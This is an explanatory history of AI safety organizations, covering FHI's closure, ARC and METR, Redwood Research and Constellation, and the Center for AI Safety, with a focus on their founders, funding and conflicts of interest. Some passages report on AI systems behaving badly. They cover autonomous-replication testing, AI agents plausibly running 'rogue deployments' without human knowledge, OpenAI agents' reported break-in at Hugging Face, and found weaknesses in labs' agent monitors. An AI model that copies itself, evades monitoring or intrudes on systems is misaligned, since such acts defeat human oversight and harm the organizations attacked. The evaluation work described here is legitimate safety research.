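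Oxford has said much less. It told Ough in a statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI "after such consideration". The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that a spokesperson called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a specific reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately given him the reason that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

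Some of the evidence against FHI comes from people who worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticized Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one.

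FHI and the faculty also differed over what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued heavily cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, which published more conventional academic work, was still operating in the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024. This suggests the faculty's rules alone do not explain FHI's closure.

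Two later scandals made things worse but cannot have started the dispute. The first was the collapse of FTX, whose founder had become a prominent effective altruist donor. The second came in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had sent in 1996. By then the hiring freeze was more than two years old. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom reports that the university denied any connection between the email and the closure, but outsiders cannot check this.

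FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. Open Philanthropy could pay for new posts, but FHI needed the university's permission to fill them. FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford, as GovAI had done, or moving to the physics faculty. But they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and they suspected that the Philosophy Faculty had blocked the move to physics.

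### Which organizations came out of FHI

FHI's closing statement says the institute "inspired" many organizations, and Sandberg writes that it "seeded" a number of them. These descriptions could mean that an organization started inside FHI, that a former staff member started it, or only that its founders knew FHI's work.

#### Founded inside FHI

GovAI is the only major independent governance organization that clearly developed within FHI, though it began at Yale. Dafoe brought the project with him to FHI, which hosted it for several years and gave it colleagues and an Oxford affiliation. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism also jointly ran the smaller Global Priorities Project, which studied how to set policy priorities and handle new technological risks.

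AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence and expert opinion on the future of AI, may not have originated at FHI. Ough writes that Katja Grace began the project that became AI Impacts with Owain Evans and others at FHI. But the *Timeline of AI safety* dates the group's launch to 2014, and the survey of AI researchers for which Sandberg credits Grace dates from 2017. AI Impacts therefore seems to predate its best-known collaboration with FHI, so it is safer not to count it as an FHI offshoot.

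#### Founded or first led by FHI alumni

The best-documented case is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became its first executive director. Sandberg calls him "instrumental in making it real" and dates the centre to 2012, though other sources often give 2013. FHI supplied an experienced organizer, but the centre already had its founders, a university and at least one prospective donor.

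Dafoe is also a co-founder and trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. Miles Brundage, first author of an influential 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that came out of an FHI workshop, worked at OpenAI and later founded an organization.

It is unclear whether the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University grew out of FHI. CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, a former head of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Matheny is sometimes counted as an FHI alumnus, but the tie is less well documented than Ó hÉigeartaigh's or Dafoe's, and Ough's history of the institute does not mention him or CSET.

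CSET opened in 2019 with the $55 million from Open Philanthropy, more than three times the total of the GovAI grants in the table. CSET and GovAI therefore share an early funder, whether or not they share a parent institute. Someone reading a list of organizations led by FHI alumni could easily mistake this shared source of funding for FHI's influence.

Still, "seedbed" describes FHI's effect on careers fairly well. Staff had contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that the institute offered an extension to only about 30% of them. From 2018 it also ran a two-year programme for young researchers. Even at FHI's best, people it had trained were constantly leaving, and after 2020 the hiring freeze pushed out more. Some of the network that former staff now cite as an achievement exists because the institute could not keep its people. It is also hard to know how much FHI changed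 them, since it recruited people who already cared about these subjects and might have started similar organizations without it.

#### Influenced by FHI's writing

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a 2021 report on extreme risks, which Ord and other FHI researchers helped to write. This collaboration does not show that FHI founded the think tank. Ough claims more broadly that Bostrom's work inspired most of the organizations now studying existential risk "to some degree". This is plausible, because Bostrom helped to define the subject, but the phrase "to some degree" is loose enough to cover almost any organization in the field.

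Elon Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Both men then helped to start OpenAI. Bostrom's book may have affected their decision, but OpenAI did not begin inside FHI, and neither man had worked there. An organization can't be traced to FHI just because its founders had read Bostrom, whether it builds frontier AI or studies how to govern it.

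## The Alignment Research Center and METR

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) after working at OpenAI. In 2022 he hired Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, to start the team that became METR.

### How Christiano founded ARC

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI in 2017, according to TIME, and led its work on aligning language models. He was one of the main designers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by helpfulness and the model learns to give answers it predicts they will rank highly.

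Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. His short April post, *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), presents ARC as a new nonprofit for alignment research with a staff of one. He began with theory because he thought it had a good chance of producing big improvements within a few years, and that the leading labs would probably put them into practice. He expected to test the resulting techniques later, and also to work on forecasting and strategy then. He did not mention measuring what the labs' models could do, explain why he had left OpenAI, or name a donor.

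ARC's first funder is uncertain. The earliest donor on record is Open Philanthropy, which had given ARC over $260,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. That money could have arrived at any point in ARC's first fifteen months, and someone else, perhaps Christiano himself, may have funded it first. ARC probably needed little money at the start. Christiano took no salary even in 2022, when ARC had eight employees, according to tax data republished by Give Freely, a website about charities.

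Open Philanthropy soon gave more. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts its grants to ARC in 2022 at about $1.5 million. If both figures are right, most of that came after July, as the evaluations team was taking shape. ARC also received a grant from FTX. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, records two more large grants: $1.5 million from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the American charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs promise part of their wealth to charity. Cause IQ lists when it found these grants, in 2024 and 2025, not when they were paid. Effective Ventures administered money for other projects and donors, so it may have been passing on someone else's money. ARC's revenue in 2023, its last year with the evaluations team, was about $10 million.

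ARC's three directors in 2022 were Christiano, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky, who was also secretary and treasurer, helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, so he had a formal role at both the donor and the grantee. This list comes from tax data for ARC's second calendar year, and the first board may have been different.

### Barnes's team at ARC

Barnes had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on predicting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI, she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. She later did similar testing from outside the lab.

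Her team at ARC took the name ARC Evals. In an early job advertisement on the EA Forum, Barnes wrote that the team wanted to create measurements that labs could base commitments on. For example, a lab might promise that once its models reached a certain level of ability, it would not train larger ones until it had reached a certain level of alignment. In September 2023, the team described such commitments, calling them "responsible scaling policies". According to METR, many AI developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

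The first tests looked for "autonomous replication", the ability of a model to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. ARC Evals divided the problem into smaller tasks, such as installing an open-source language model on a server. Researchers ran the model in a loop and asked it at each step for its next action, such as running code or opening a web page. If the action was safe and legal, they carried it out and sent back the result. Otherwise they simulated the result. When a model tried to send an email, for instance, a researcher intercepted it and replied in the recipient's place. If a model got stuck, the researchers also made small changes to the prompts to see whether it could then succeed.

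Even the best public models of the time seemed to fail at fairly basic steps. The team cautioned that its tests were not yet robust, partly because it had not trained the models further, or fine-tuned them, to correct their weaknesses.

ARC housed ARC Evals, and Christiano and Karnofsky advised it, but the team described itself as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work. In some practical ways it was closer to Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, on whose board Christiano sat. Barnes wrote that Redwood's training programmes and other community work were her team's biggest single source of recruits, supplying three employees and two people working on a trial basis. The team also started out in Constellation, a shared office linked to Redwood, so it did not have to find its own. Barnes mentioned these facts while defending Redwood against criticism, and she warned readers that she was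 "socially very close with Redwood".

### The spin-out and METR's leaders

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and it took the name METR on 4 December. The announcement, as summarized in METR's *Updates*, refers to an "incubation period at ARC", so ARC counts as METR's incubator as well as its legal host. Emma Abele, who had started working with Barnes in March, helped set up the new charity.

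The separation seems to have taken until the spring of 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* reproduces figures from METR's tax filing for that year. METR ended the year with net assets of $5,404,631, exactly equal to its surplus for the year, so the new corporation must have started 2024 with no net assets. Six of the twelve people in the filing were also paid by a related organization, almost certainly ARC. For four of them, including Barnes, that pay was between 30% and 33% of their total for the year, about what four months on ARC's payroll would produce.

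At about the same time, on 26 April 2024, METR's president, Abele, became executive director, and Barnes became head of research. This arrangement may have lasted only a few months. The 2024 filing lists Abele as "CEO/COO" and Barnes as "CTO/CEO". If each pair of titles is in chronological order, Barnes took back the top job before the end of 2024, before Abele went on leave in February 2025. The filing could also reflect the titles they held when METR submitted it, in which case the change may have happened when Abele went on leave.

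Barnes is now chief executive, and Chris Painter is president. Before METR, Painter held a fellowship at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. He was on METR's policy staff in 2024 and now leads its dealings with governments and labs. In September 2026 he gave the US Senate written testimony about the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

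The evidence about METR's board is incomplete. Abele is a member, according to METR's *Emma Abele*, and has continued to advise METR during her leave. Christiano was once a member, but METR's *Paul Christiano* gives no dates and states that he is no longer affiliated with METR. The 2024 filing lists Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, as an unpaid director. It also lists Rajiv Dattani, who later co-founded an AI insurance company, as chief operating officer and treasurer. An American charity can give either post to someone who is not a director, so the filing doesn't establish that Dattani was on the board.

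### Who pays METR

Which funder counts as METR's first depends on whether its time as a team inside ARC is included. That team relied on ARC's donors, and Open Philanthropy is the earliest of them on record. As a separate charity, METR received what it calls its first "institutional-scale funding" from the Audacious Project, ten months after changing its name.

The Audacious Project, a programme at the conference organization TED, brings wealthy donors together to support a new group of charities each year. In October 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the policy research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which would leave about $21 million for RAND. METR would test whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while RAND would mainly study how people could misuse them.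 The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets the goal of making it possible, by 2027, to rigorously evaluate the safety of any new AI system before its release.

The Audacious donors include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott, the Skoll Foundation and the Emerson Collective. None of these four was an early funder of AI safety. METR did not say which Audacious donors paid for Canary, so the list shows only what kind of donor supported the project.

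METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, nearly all of it in donations, and spent $8.2 million. It is unclear how much of that income was new, because some may have been an instalment of the Audacious award or money that ARC had raised for the team and handed over at the spin-out.

METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious award and over eight times what it spent in 2024. Because these are commitments, some of the money may take years to arrive. METR plans to spend it on measuring what AI systems can do autonomously, tracking how far they speed up their own development, testing the labs' monitoring and investigating incidents.

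METR names many of its supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, two long-established American foundations with no special connection to AI safety. Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute also support it. Several supporters come from effective altruism or close to it: Longview Philanthropy, SFF, and Effektiv Spenden, a German organization that directs donors to charities it considers especially effective. METR also earns a small income from a contract with the European AI Office.

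Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is not on METR's list of funders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR "deliberately diversified away" from Coefficient Giving's money. But the article quotes no METR policy to that effect, and the restriction METR prints beside its list concerns lab employees. The list also ends with "many others", so it may be incomplete.

METR had a good reason to avoid grants from Coefficient, because critics could easily have attacked them. Karnofsky, who co-founded and helped run Coefficient, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, whose models METR evaluates. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he joined Anthropic's staff himself in January 2025.

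A gift to RAND also makes it seem more likely that METR did not want Open Philanthropy's money than that Open Philanthropy did not want to give it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND, METR's partner on Canary, $10 million over three years for its work on the project, so it was evidently willing to support it. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* dates the gift to September 2025. The conclusion that METR did not want the money remains an inference, and METR has not confirmed it in its list of supporters or its rules for donors.

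### METR's rule on donations from lab employees

METR has changed its position on donations from people who work at the labs. In a fundraising appeal on the EA Forum, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. She listed this as one of the ways METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The appeal seems to date from 2025, because a reader who replied to it described the Audacious award as coming the year before.

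METR now refuses these donations altogether. *Why donate?*, a page on its website, states that METR cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The page gives no reason. It mentions the *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in the first half of 2026, so this version dates from then or later. METR therefore adopted the ban at some point between the 2025 appeal and the autumn of 2026.

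The ban could be expensive. Barnes said in her appeal that METR competes with the labs for researchers, that the labs' salaries were "skyrocketing", and that fundraising limited how many people METR could hire. Lab employees are also about to become some of the richest potential donors in the field. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that outside scrutiny of AI will come to depend on the labs' share prices, as their founders and staff turn their shares into donations. METR's ban avoids the most direct form of this dependence, and the $71 million suggests METR can afford it.

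But the ban, as METR states it, covers employees and not investors. Jaan Tallinn, whose money paid for METR's 2026 grant from SFF, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. METR also accepts money from pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people. The words "at the direction of" should stop an employee from using such a fund to send a gift to METR, but they don't clearly apply to an employee who gives to the fund and lets its managers choose.

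### Whether METR is independent

METR reports that it has taken no funding from AI companies, so the case against its independence is weak if it rests on labs paying for its work. It does accept "significant free tokens", which are free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens have some value, but an evaluator needs access to the models anyway, and the companies could still refuse it if METR paid.

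*Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with solving the funding problem but points out that companies let it test unreleased models voluntarily. No law requires them to admit an outside evaluator. Companies could therefore respond to a critical report by denying METR the access it needs for its next one, and METR might soften its findings to avoid that.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had never meant to claim that it audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight". Its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was an informal trial. The team had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody formally expected its results to affect the companies' release decisions. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version. METR's main aim was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators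 could use.

This candid answer largely concedes the point for 2022 and 2023, but it is less useful now because METR has since become more ambitious. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the *Frontier Risk Report* the "most rigorous independent assessment" so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, so METR has to show that it is independent. For that study, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them.

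The best evidence in METR's favour is that it has published results a company would not want to advertise. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood employee, also found several.

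These studies do not settle the matter, because the companies agreed to all of them. A company that expected worse results could have declined to take part, and readers cannot see what, if anything, METR left out of the published reports. METR also has more to lose now that its access is deeper. If a lab had shut METR out in 2023, an informal trial would have ended, but now METR would lose a large part of its work.

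Personal ties are the other reason for doubt. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board while Barnes was building her team there, and he later advised METR without pay. METR discloses in *Holden Karnofsky* that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Christiano later worked on AI testing for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. METR lists both men as former advisers with no current affiliation, and their past roles give them no formal say in its reports today. METR's general policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

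METR's recent recruits come from a narrower circle than its donors. Its technical staff include Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, and Tom Cunningham, an economist from OpenAI, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Ryan Greenblatt is also on the technical staff. In September 2026, TNW described him as chief scientist of Redwood. He had spent six days at OpenAI for Redwood, investigating the Hugging Face attack with two METR researchers. He therefore seems to have joined METR that autumn, though its staff list does not make clear whether he has given up his Redwood post.

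The broader funding still matters despite these appointments, because donors and staff affect independence in different ways. A foundation such as Pew makes it easier for METR to survive if another donor objects to a report and stops giving. It does little to change which dangers METR's researchers consider likely or whose arguments they trust, and people who have worked at Open Philanthropy or Redwood may well agree with one another on those questions. METR could hardly avoid hiring such people, since few others have studied how an AI system might escape human control. In a reply to Barnes's appeal, one reader who praised METR's work suggested that it was probably not the best choice for donations from individual effective altruists, partly because the Audacious award showed that it could raise money elsewhere.

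## Redwood Research and Constellation

Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, ran Constellation, the shared office where Barnes's team started out. On its blog, Redwood says it studies the risks of powerful AI and ways to reduce them, focusing on "AI control", or methods of using AI models safely even if they are trying to subvert the safeguards.

### The founders and the first board

Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris and Bill Zito founded Redwood Research. When Redwood took questions on the EA Forum in October 2021, it had a staff of ten. Thomas was chief executive, Shlegeris was chief technology officer, and Zito was chief operating officer and also wrote software. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates Redwood's founding to 2019, but Shlegeris has worked there only since mid-2021, and Open Philanthropy still called it "new" when describing its 2021 grants. It is unclear what Redwood did, or who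 funded it, before 2021.

Thomas came from academic science. Redwood Research lists his degrees in mathematics, physics and computer science from MIT, Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford, and his publications range from quantum gravity to predicting the structure of biological molecules. Redwood didn't say in its early posts where Zito had worked before.

According to Redwood Research, Shlegeris has a computer science degree from the Australian National University and worked at MIRI before Redwood. He joined MIRI in 2017 after about three years as a software engineer, including at PayPal and the hiring company Triplebyte. He was a researcher at MIRI for about two years, though critics of Redwood later wrote that he spent a good part of that time recruiting.

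Shlegeris was interested in AI risk long before he took the job. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he recalls reading LessWrong as a child in about 2010 and feeling that the future would be very good as long as AI did not kill everyone. He now thinks people could stay in control of AI and still waste nearly all of the future's potential, and he regards an AI takeover as one of several dangers of similar size. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who recorded the podcast with him, adds that people at MIRI see the long-run future very differently from the two of them.

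Shlegeris therefore seems to have kept the rationalist community's original worry while rejecting some of MIRI's conclusions. MIRI had concentrated on theory, whereas Redwood planned to experiment on real models to find out how to make other people's theoretical ideas work.

The first board on record consisted of Thomas, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Only Thomas worked at Redwood, so the two outsiders could outvote him. Both outsiders had other ties to Redwood. Christiano had proposed one of its first projects and wrote publicly about why it excited him, and Open Philanthropy was Redwood's main funder. Christiano and Karnofsky also both sat on ARC's board in 2022.

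Redwood seems to have had no incubator or fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy's grant records name Redwood itself as the recipient.

The founders argued for a separate organization on the grounds that people who worked only on alignment would find it easier to stay focused on the most important problems. In one of its answers on the forum, Redwood estimated that about 100 people were doing alignment research out of concern about existential risk, and that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. The labs might also house such research, with less risk of failure but less potential. Redwood called itself "longtermist" rather than effective altruist, though it was posting and advertising jobs on the effective altruism movement's own forum.

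Another answer listed the difficulties ahead, including finding people who could lead machine learning projects and keeping Redwood "functional and coordinated" as it grew. Thomas later admitted that Redwood had got the second one wrong.

### What Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy says it gave Redwood four grants totalling $9,420,000 in 2021, which its employee Nick Beckstead investigated. Good Ventures lists only two grants, worth $8,790,000. The $630,000 difference may be because the Good Ventures record is older or because another donor paid for the other two. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood a single grant of $10,700,000, intended to last 18 months.

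| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Redwood, general support | $9,420,000 |
| August 2022 | Redwood, general support | $10,700,000 |
| After August 2022 | Redwood, general support | $5,300,000 |
| June 2023 | Constellation, office space | $3,000,000 |
| After June 2023 | Constellation, general support | $3,200,000 |
| 2025 or later | Redwood, work with outside researchers | $1,100,000 |

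Redwood's four entries total $26,520,000, and Constellation's two total $6,200,000. These were large sums for such a young group. Redwood's 2021 grants alone far exceeded what Open Philanthropy had given ARC and GovAI together by July 2022.

Other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had contributed $1.27 million by early 2023, according to an anonymous critique of Redwood published that March. The FTX Future Fund awarded Redwood $6.6 million, but Redwood never received it. Open Philanthropy made the earliest dated donation, but the critique gives no dates for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, some of which may have come earlier.

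### A shared office

About $7 million, roughly a third of the money Redwood had received by early 2023, went to Constellation. Redwood created the office to help longtermist organizations share knowledge and work together, according to a Redwood hiring post. People from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* records a $3 million grant for the office in June 2023. By then, people from roughly 20 organizations were using it.

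Redwood was therefore running an office for its main funder's staff as well as its own. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the space, according to the 2023 critique. The shared office helped a small field because people could discuss problems in person instead of writing papers about them, and new teams did not have to find a lease. But grantmakers also saw far more of Redwood than of applicants in other cities. The critique argued that this gave Redwood little reason to publish, because the people who decided on its funding already knew its plans.

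The office was still "a project of Redwood Research" at the time of the June 2023 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support*, the record of the next grant, describes it as "an independent research center". The office therefore separated from Redwood after June 2023, but neither record gives a date. It now belongs to the Constellation Institute, which Constellation describes as an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit.

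### The 2023 critique and the replies

The critique appeared on the EA Forum at the end of March 2023. Its several anonymous authors had sent Redwood a draft, and they thanked its staff for corrections. They argued that Redwood had produced too little for its money, was too close to its funder, hired almost entirely from the effective altruism movement, and had too few senior researchers. They also accused its managers of treating some employees badly.

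Thomas conceded much of the first point. He wrote in the comments that Redwood's output was too low and that its worst mistake was growing too quickly, which had strained inexperienced managers and given some employees "an unexpectedly bad experience". But he defended the quality of the work and thought the critics had overlooked Redwood's most important result, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a model.

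The two sides also disagreed about Redwood's first big project, an attempt to train a language model never to write about someone being injured. The critics thought Redwood would have foreseen that the project would fall well short if it had searched the literature better, because hundreds of researchers had already failed at similar tasks. Thomas replied that Redwood had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting.

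Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that any ambitious project looks doomed after it fails, and said colleagues had advised him against several projects that later succeeded. The critics replied that they objected to how Redwood had approached the problem, not to its choice of problem. Steinhardt partly agreed, since he thought Redwood should have started with a simpler version.

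#### Which figures were right

The funding totals in the critique match the grant records. In the comments, a reader judged Redwood's research against the full $20 million from Open Philanthropy. Thomas replied that about a third of that was for the office, as the critique had already mentioned. The authors then clarified this in the text and suggested that readers use $14 million instead.

They also had to correct a claim that no other nonprofit lab funded by Open Philanthropy had received nearly as much. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million in 2017. One author admitted not having known that OpenAI was ever a nonprofit. The revised text made an exception for OpenAI but argued that it was a poor comparison because it had since taken on other investors and changed its legal form.

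It is harder to tell whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given it to other labs if Redwood had not existed, because the funder was short of staff time to assess grants rather than money. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had used up some of that time, and that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund several academics he considered obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then explained that Steinhardt's list had arrived during a busy period of work with organizations hit by the FTX collapse, and regretted not contacting at least a few of the academics sooner. This exchange supports the critics more than Nanda intended, because if grantmakers' time was the scarce resource, an organization that shared their office had an advantage.

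#### Ties to the funder

The critics listed several ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy. Records from the two organizations confirm the most important ones, Karnofsky's seat on the board and the shared office. The critics also said that a Redwood director was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, which fits Transformer's later report that Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

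Another allegation was that two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. The critique did not name the people or give dates. A reader asked who they were and whether the relationships had overlapped with grant decisions. The allegation remains unconfirmed. Thomas's main reply did not discuss conflicts of interest, and another reader complained about the omission.

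One commenter defended Karnofsky's board seat, arguing that funders often take seats on the boards of organizations they fund, and that after FTX collapsed, people blamed its investors for not having done so. This defence is reasonable, since a director can stop a grantee from wasting money, but it does not explain how Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood impartially when one of its chief executives shared responsibility for how Redwood was run.

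Thomas wrote in his reply that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had warned him several times against growing too fast, and that he had been wrong not to listen. People close to the funder were evidently willing to criticize Redwood in private. But Redwood grew anyway, and Open Philanthropy's second large grant was bigger than its first. Thomas did not date the warnings, so they may have come too late to affect that grant.

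#### Recruitment and experience

The claim that Redwood hired almost exclusively from effective altruism is plausible but hard to verify. Redwood advertised on the EA Forum, and Thomas did not dispute the claim in his reply, but the critics gave no count of where employees had come from. The people who endorsed Redwood when it launched came from a similarly narrow circle. The critique quotes Christiano, Cotra and Nate Soares of MIRI, whose three organizations all had people working from Constellation.

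The dispute over seniority was mostly about what counts as experience. The critics said Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which they considered equal to a new doctorate. Several readers thought four years at a leading lab was worth more. Nanda called many demands for a doctorate "gatekeeping nonsense", but he also thought Redwood should try harder to hire people with machine learning experience.

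Steinhardt considered Shlegeris a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in the field, but said he was weaker at experiments than at conceptual work. Some of the critique's contributors changed their minds about Shlegeris after reading this. Another commenter observed that every alignment organization was short of senior researchers, so telling Redwood to hire some was not very useful. These comments did not refute the critique's basic description of the staff, but its conclusion that this explained Redwood's failures remained a matter of opinion.

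#### Treatment of staff

The allegations about working conditions are the hardest to check, because the critics withheld details to protect their sources. The critics wrote that Redwood had dismissed people with little warning, in some cases after a setback in their personal lives. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked there described a similar experience, and a moderator replied with the forum's caution about anonymous posts. Someone else said they had learned from an automated email that a short contract had ended early, but attributed this to a communication problem after talking to Shlegeris.

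The critics also wrote that some people at Constellation felt they had to defer to funders and senior researchers, even at lunch. They rewrote this claim after a reader objected that the original wording was too vague to mean anything. They also removed one complaint after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere. Barnes, who used the office, said she felt comfortable there and felt no need to defer, though she said she might not notice things that bothered others.

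### Leaders and funders since 2023

Thomas was chief executive of Redwood for two years and then took the same job at Constellation. If those two years began when Redwood launched its alignment work in 2021, he left around the time the office became independent. By September 2025 he was also chair of Redwood's board, so the two organizations shared a leader although they were legally separate. Zito had been helping to run Constellation since at least spring 2023.

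Shlegeris had replaced Thomas as Redwood's chief executive by May 2024, and by that July Redwood also listed him as a board member. The change put a founder who does research himself in charge of the organization. Thomas's admission about management may help explain the change, but neither man seems to have publicly connected the two.

It isn't clear whether or when Karnofsky and Christiano left the board. Both later took jobs that would have made it awkward to stay. Karnofsky joined Anthropic. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). His main job now is leading ARC, and he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Redwood has investigated incidents at OpenAI and tested its defences, so a director of both organizations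 would have a conflict of interest.

After its August 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood another $5,300,000 for general support, in a grant it lists without a date. Its latest known grant to Redwood, listed by Good Ventures, is $1,100,000 for collaborations with outside researchers, made under a 2025 call for technical safety projects. Because that grant was for a specific purpose, it doesn't show who paid Redwood's ordinary running costs in 2025 and 2026.

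Constellation now fills seven floors and houses more than 25 organizations. It also hosts funders and people from frontier labs and government. By October 2026, Nicole Ross was its interim chief executive. According to Constellation, she had previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. Constellation did not list Thomas among its staff, but a colleague's biography mentions an unnamed president, so he may have changed jobs there rather than left.

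Constellation's staff run Astra, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with senior advisers, and support the fellowship programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI. They also run an incubator that gives founders office space, operational help and introductions to experts. An organization that goes through the incubator today will have Constellation in its founding record, even if Redwood, which started the office, was not involved.

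## The Center for AI Safety and its advocacy arm

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, helps other researchers enter the field and campaigns for AI policy. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $12 million over the next year, then stopped funding it. One of Hendrycks's two doctoral advisers was Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who also advised Redwood.

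### Hendrycks, Zhang and effective altruism

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri, and graduated from the University of Chicago in 2018, according to Wikiwand's *Dan Hendrycks*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. Scharfenberg's Boston Globe profile *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe* (2023) calls him "an evangelical turned computer scientist". He finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022. His other adviser there was Dawn Song, a computer security researcher.

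Machine learning researchers already knew Hendrycks's work by then. According to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a biography from a Singapore government conference on AI, he contributed GELU, a mathematical function inside many neural networks. He also contributed MMLU and MATH, two sets of test questions that developers used for years to compare language models.

VentureBeat reported in July 2023 that Hendrycks said he became interested in AI safety through the careers organization 80,000 Hours. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile on a personal website, adds that he met Bastian Stern through the organization and that Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised him to go into AI. Stern's role is less certain than that of 80,000 Hours because the website is a weak source.

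Hendrycks told the Boston Globe that he had never been an adherent of effective altruism, and that AI safety "can, and does, stand apart from effective altruism". Quoting the interview, VentureBeat contrasted this with his funding from Open Philanthropy and the career advice he took from 80,000 Hours. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because people can take a movement's career advice without joining it. VentureBeat reports that Sam Altman, who has criticized effective altruism, also completed the 80,000 Hours course.

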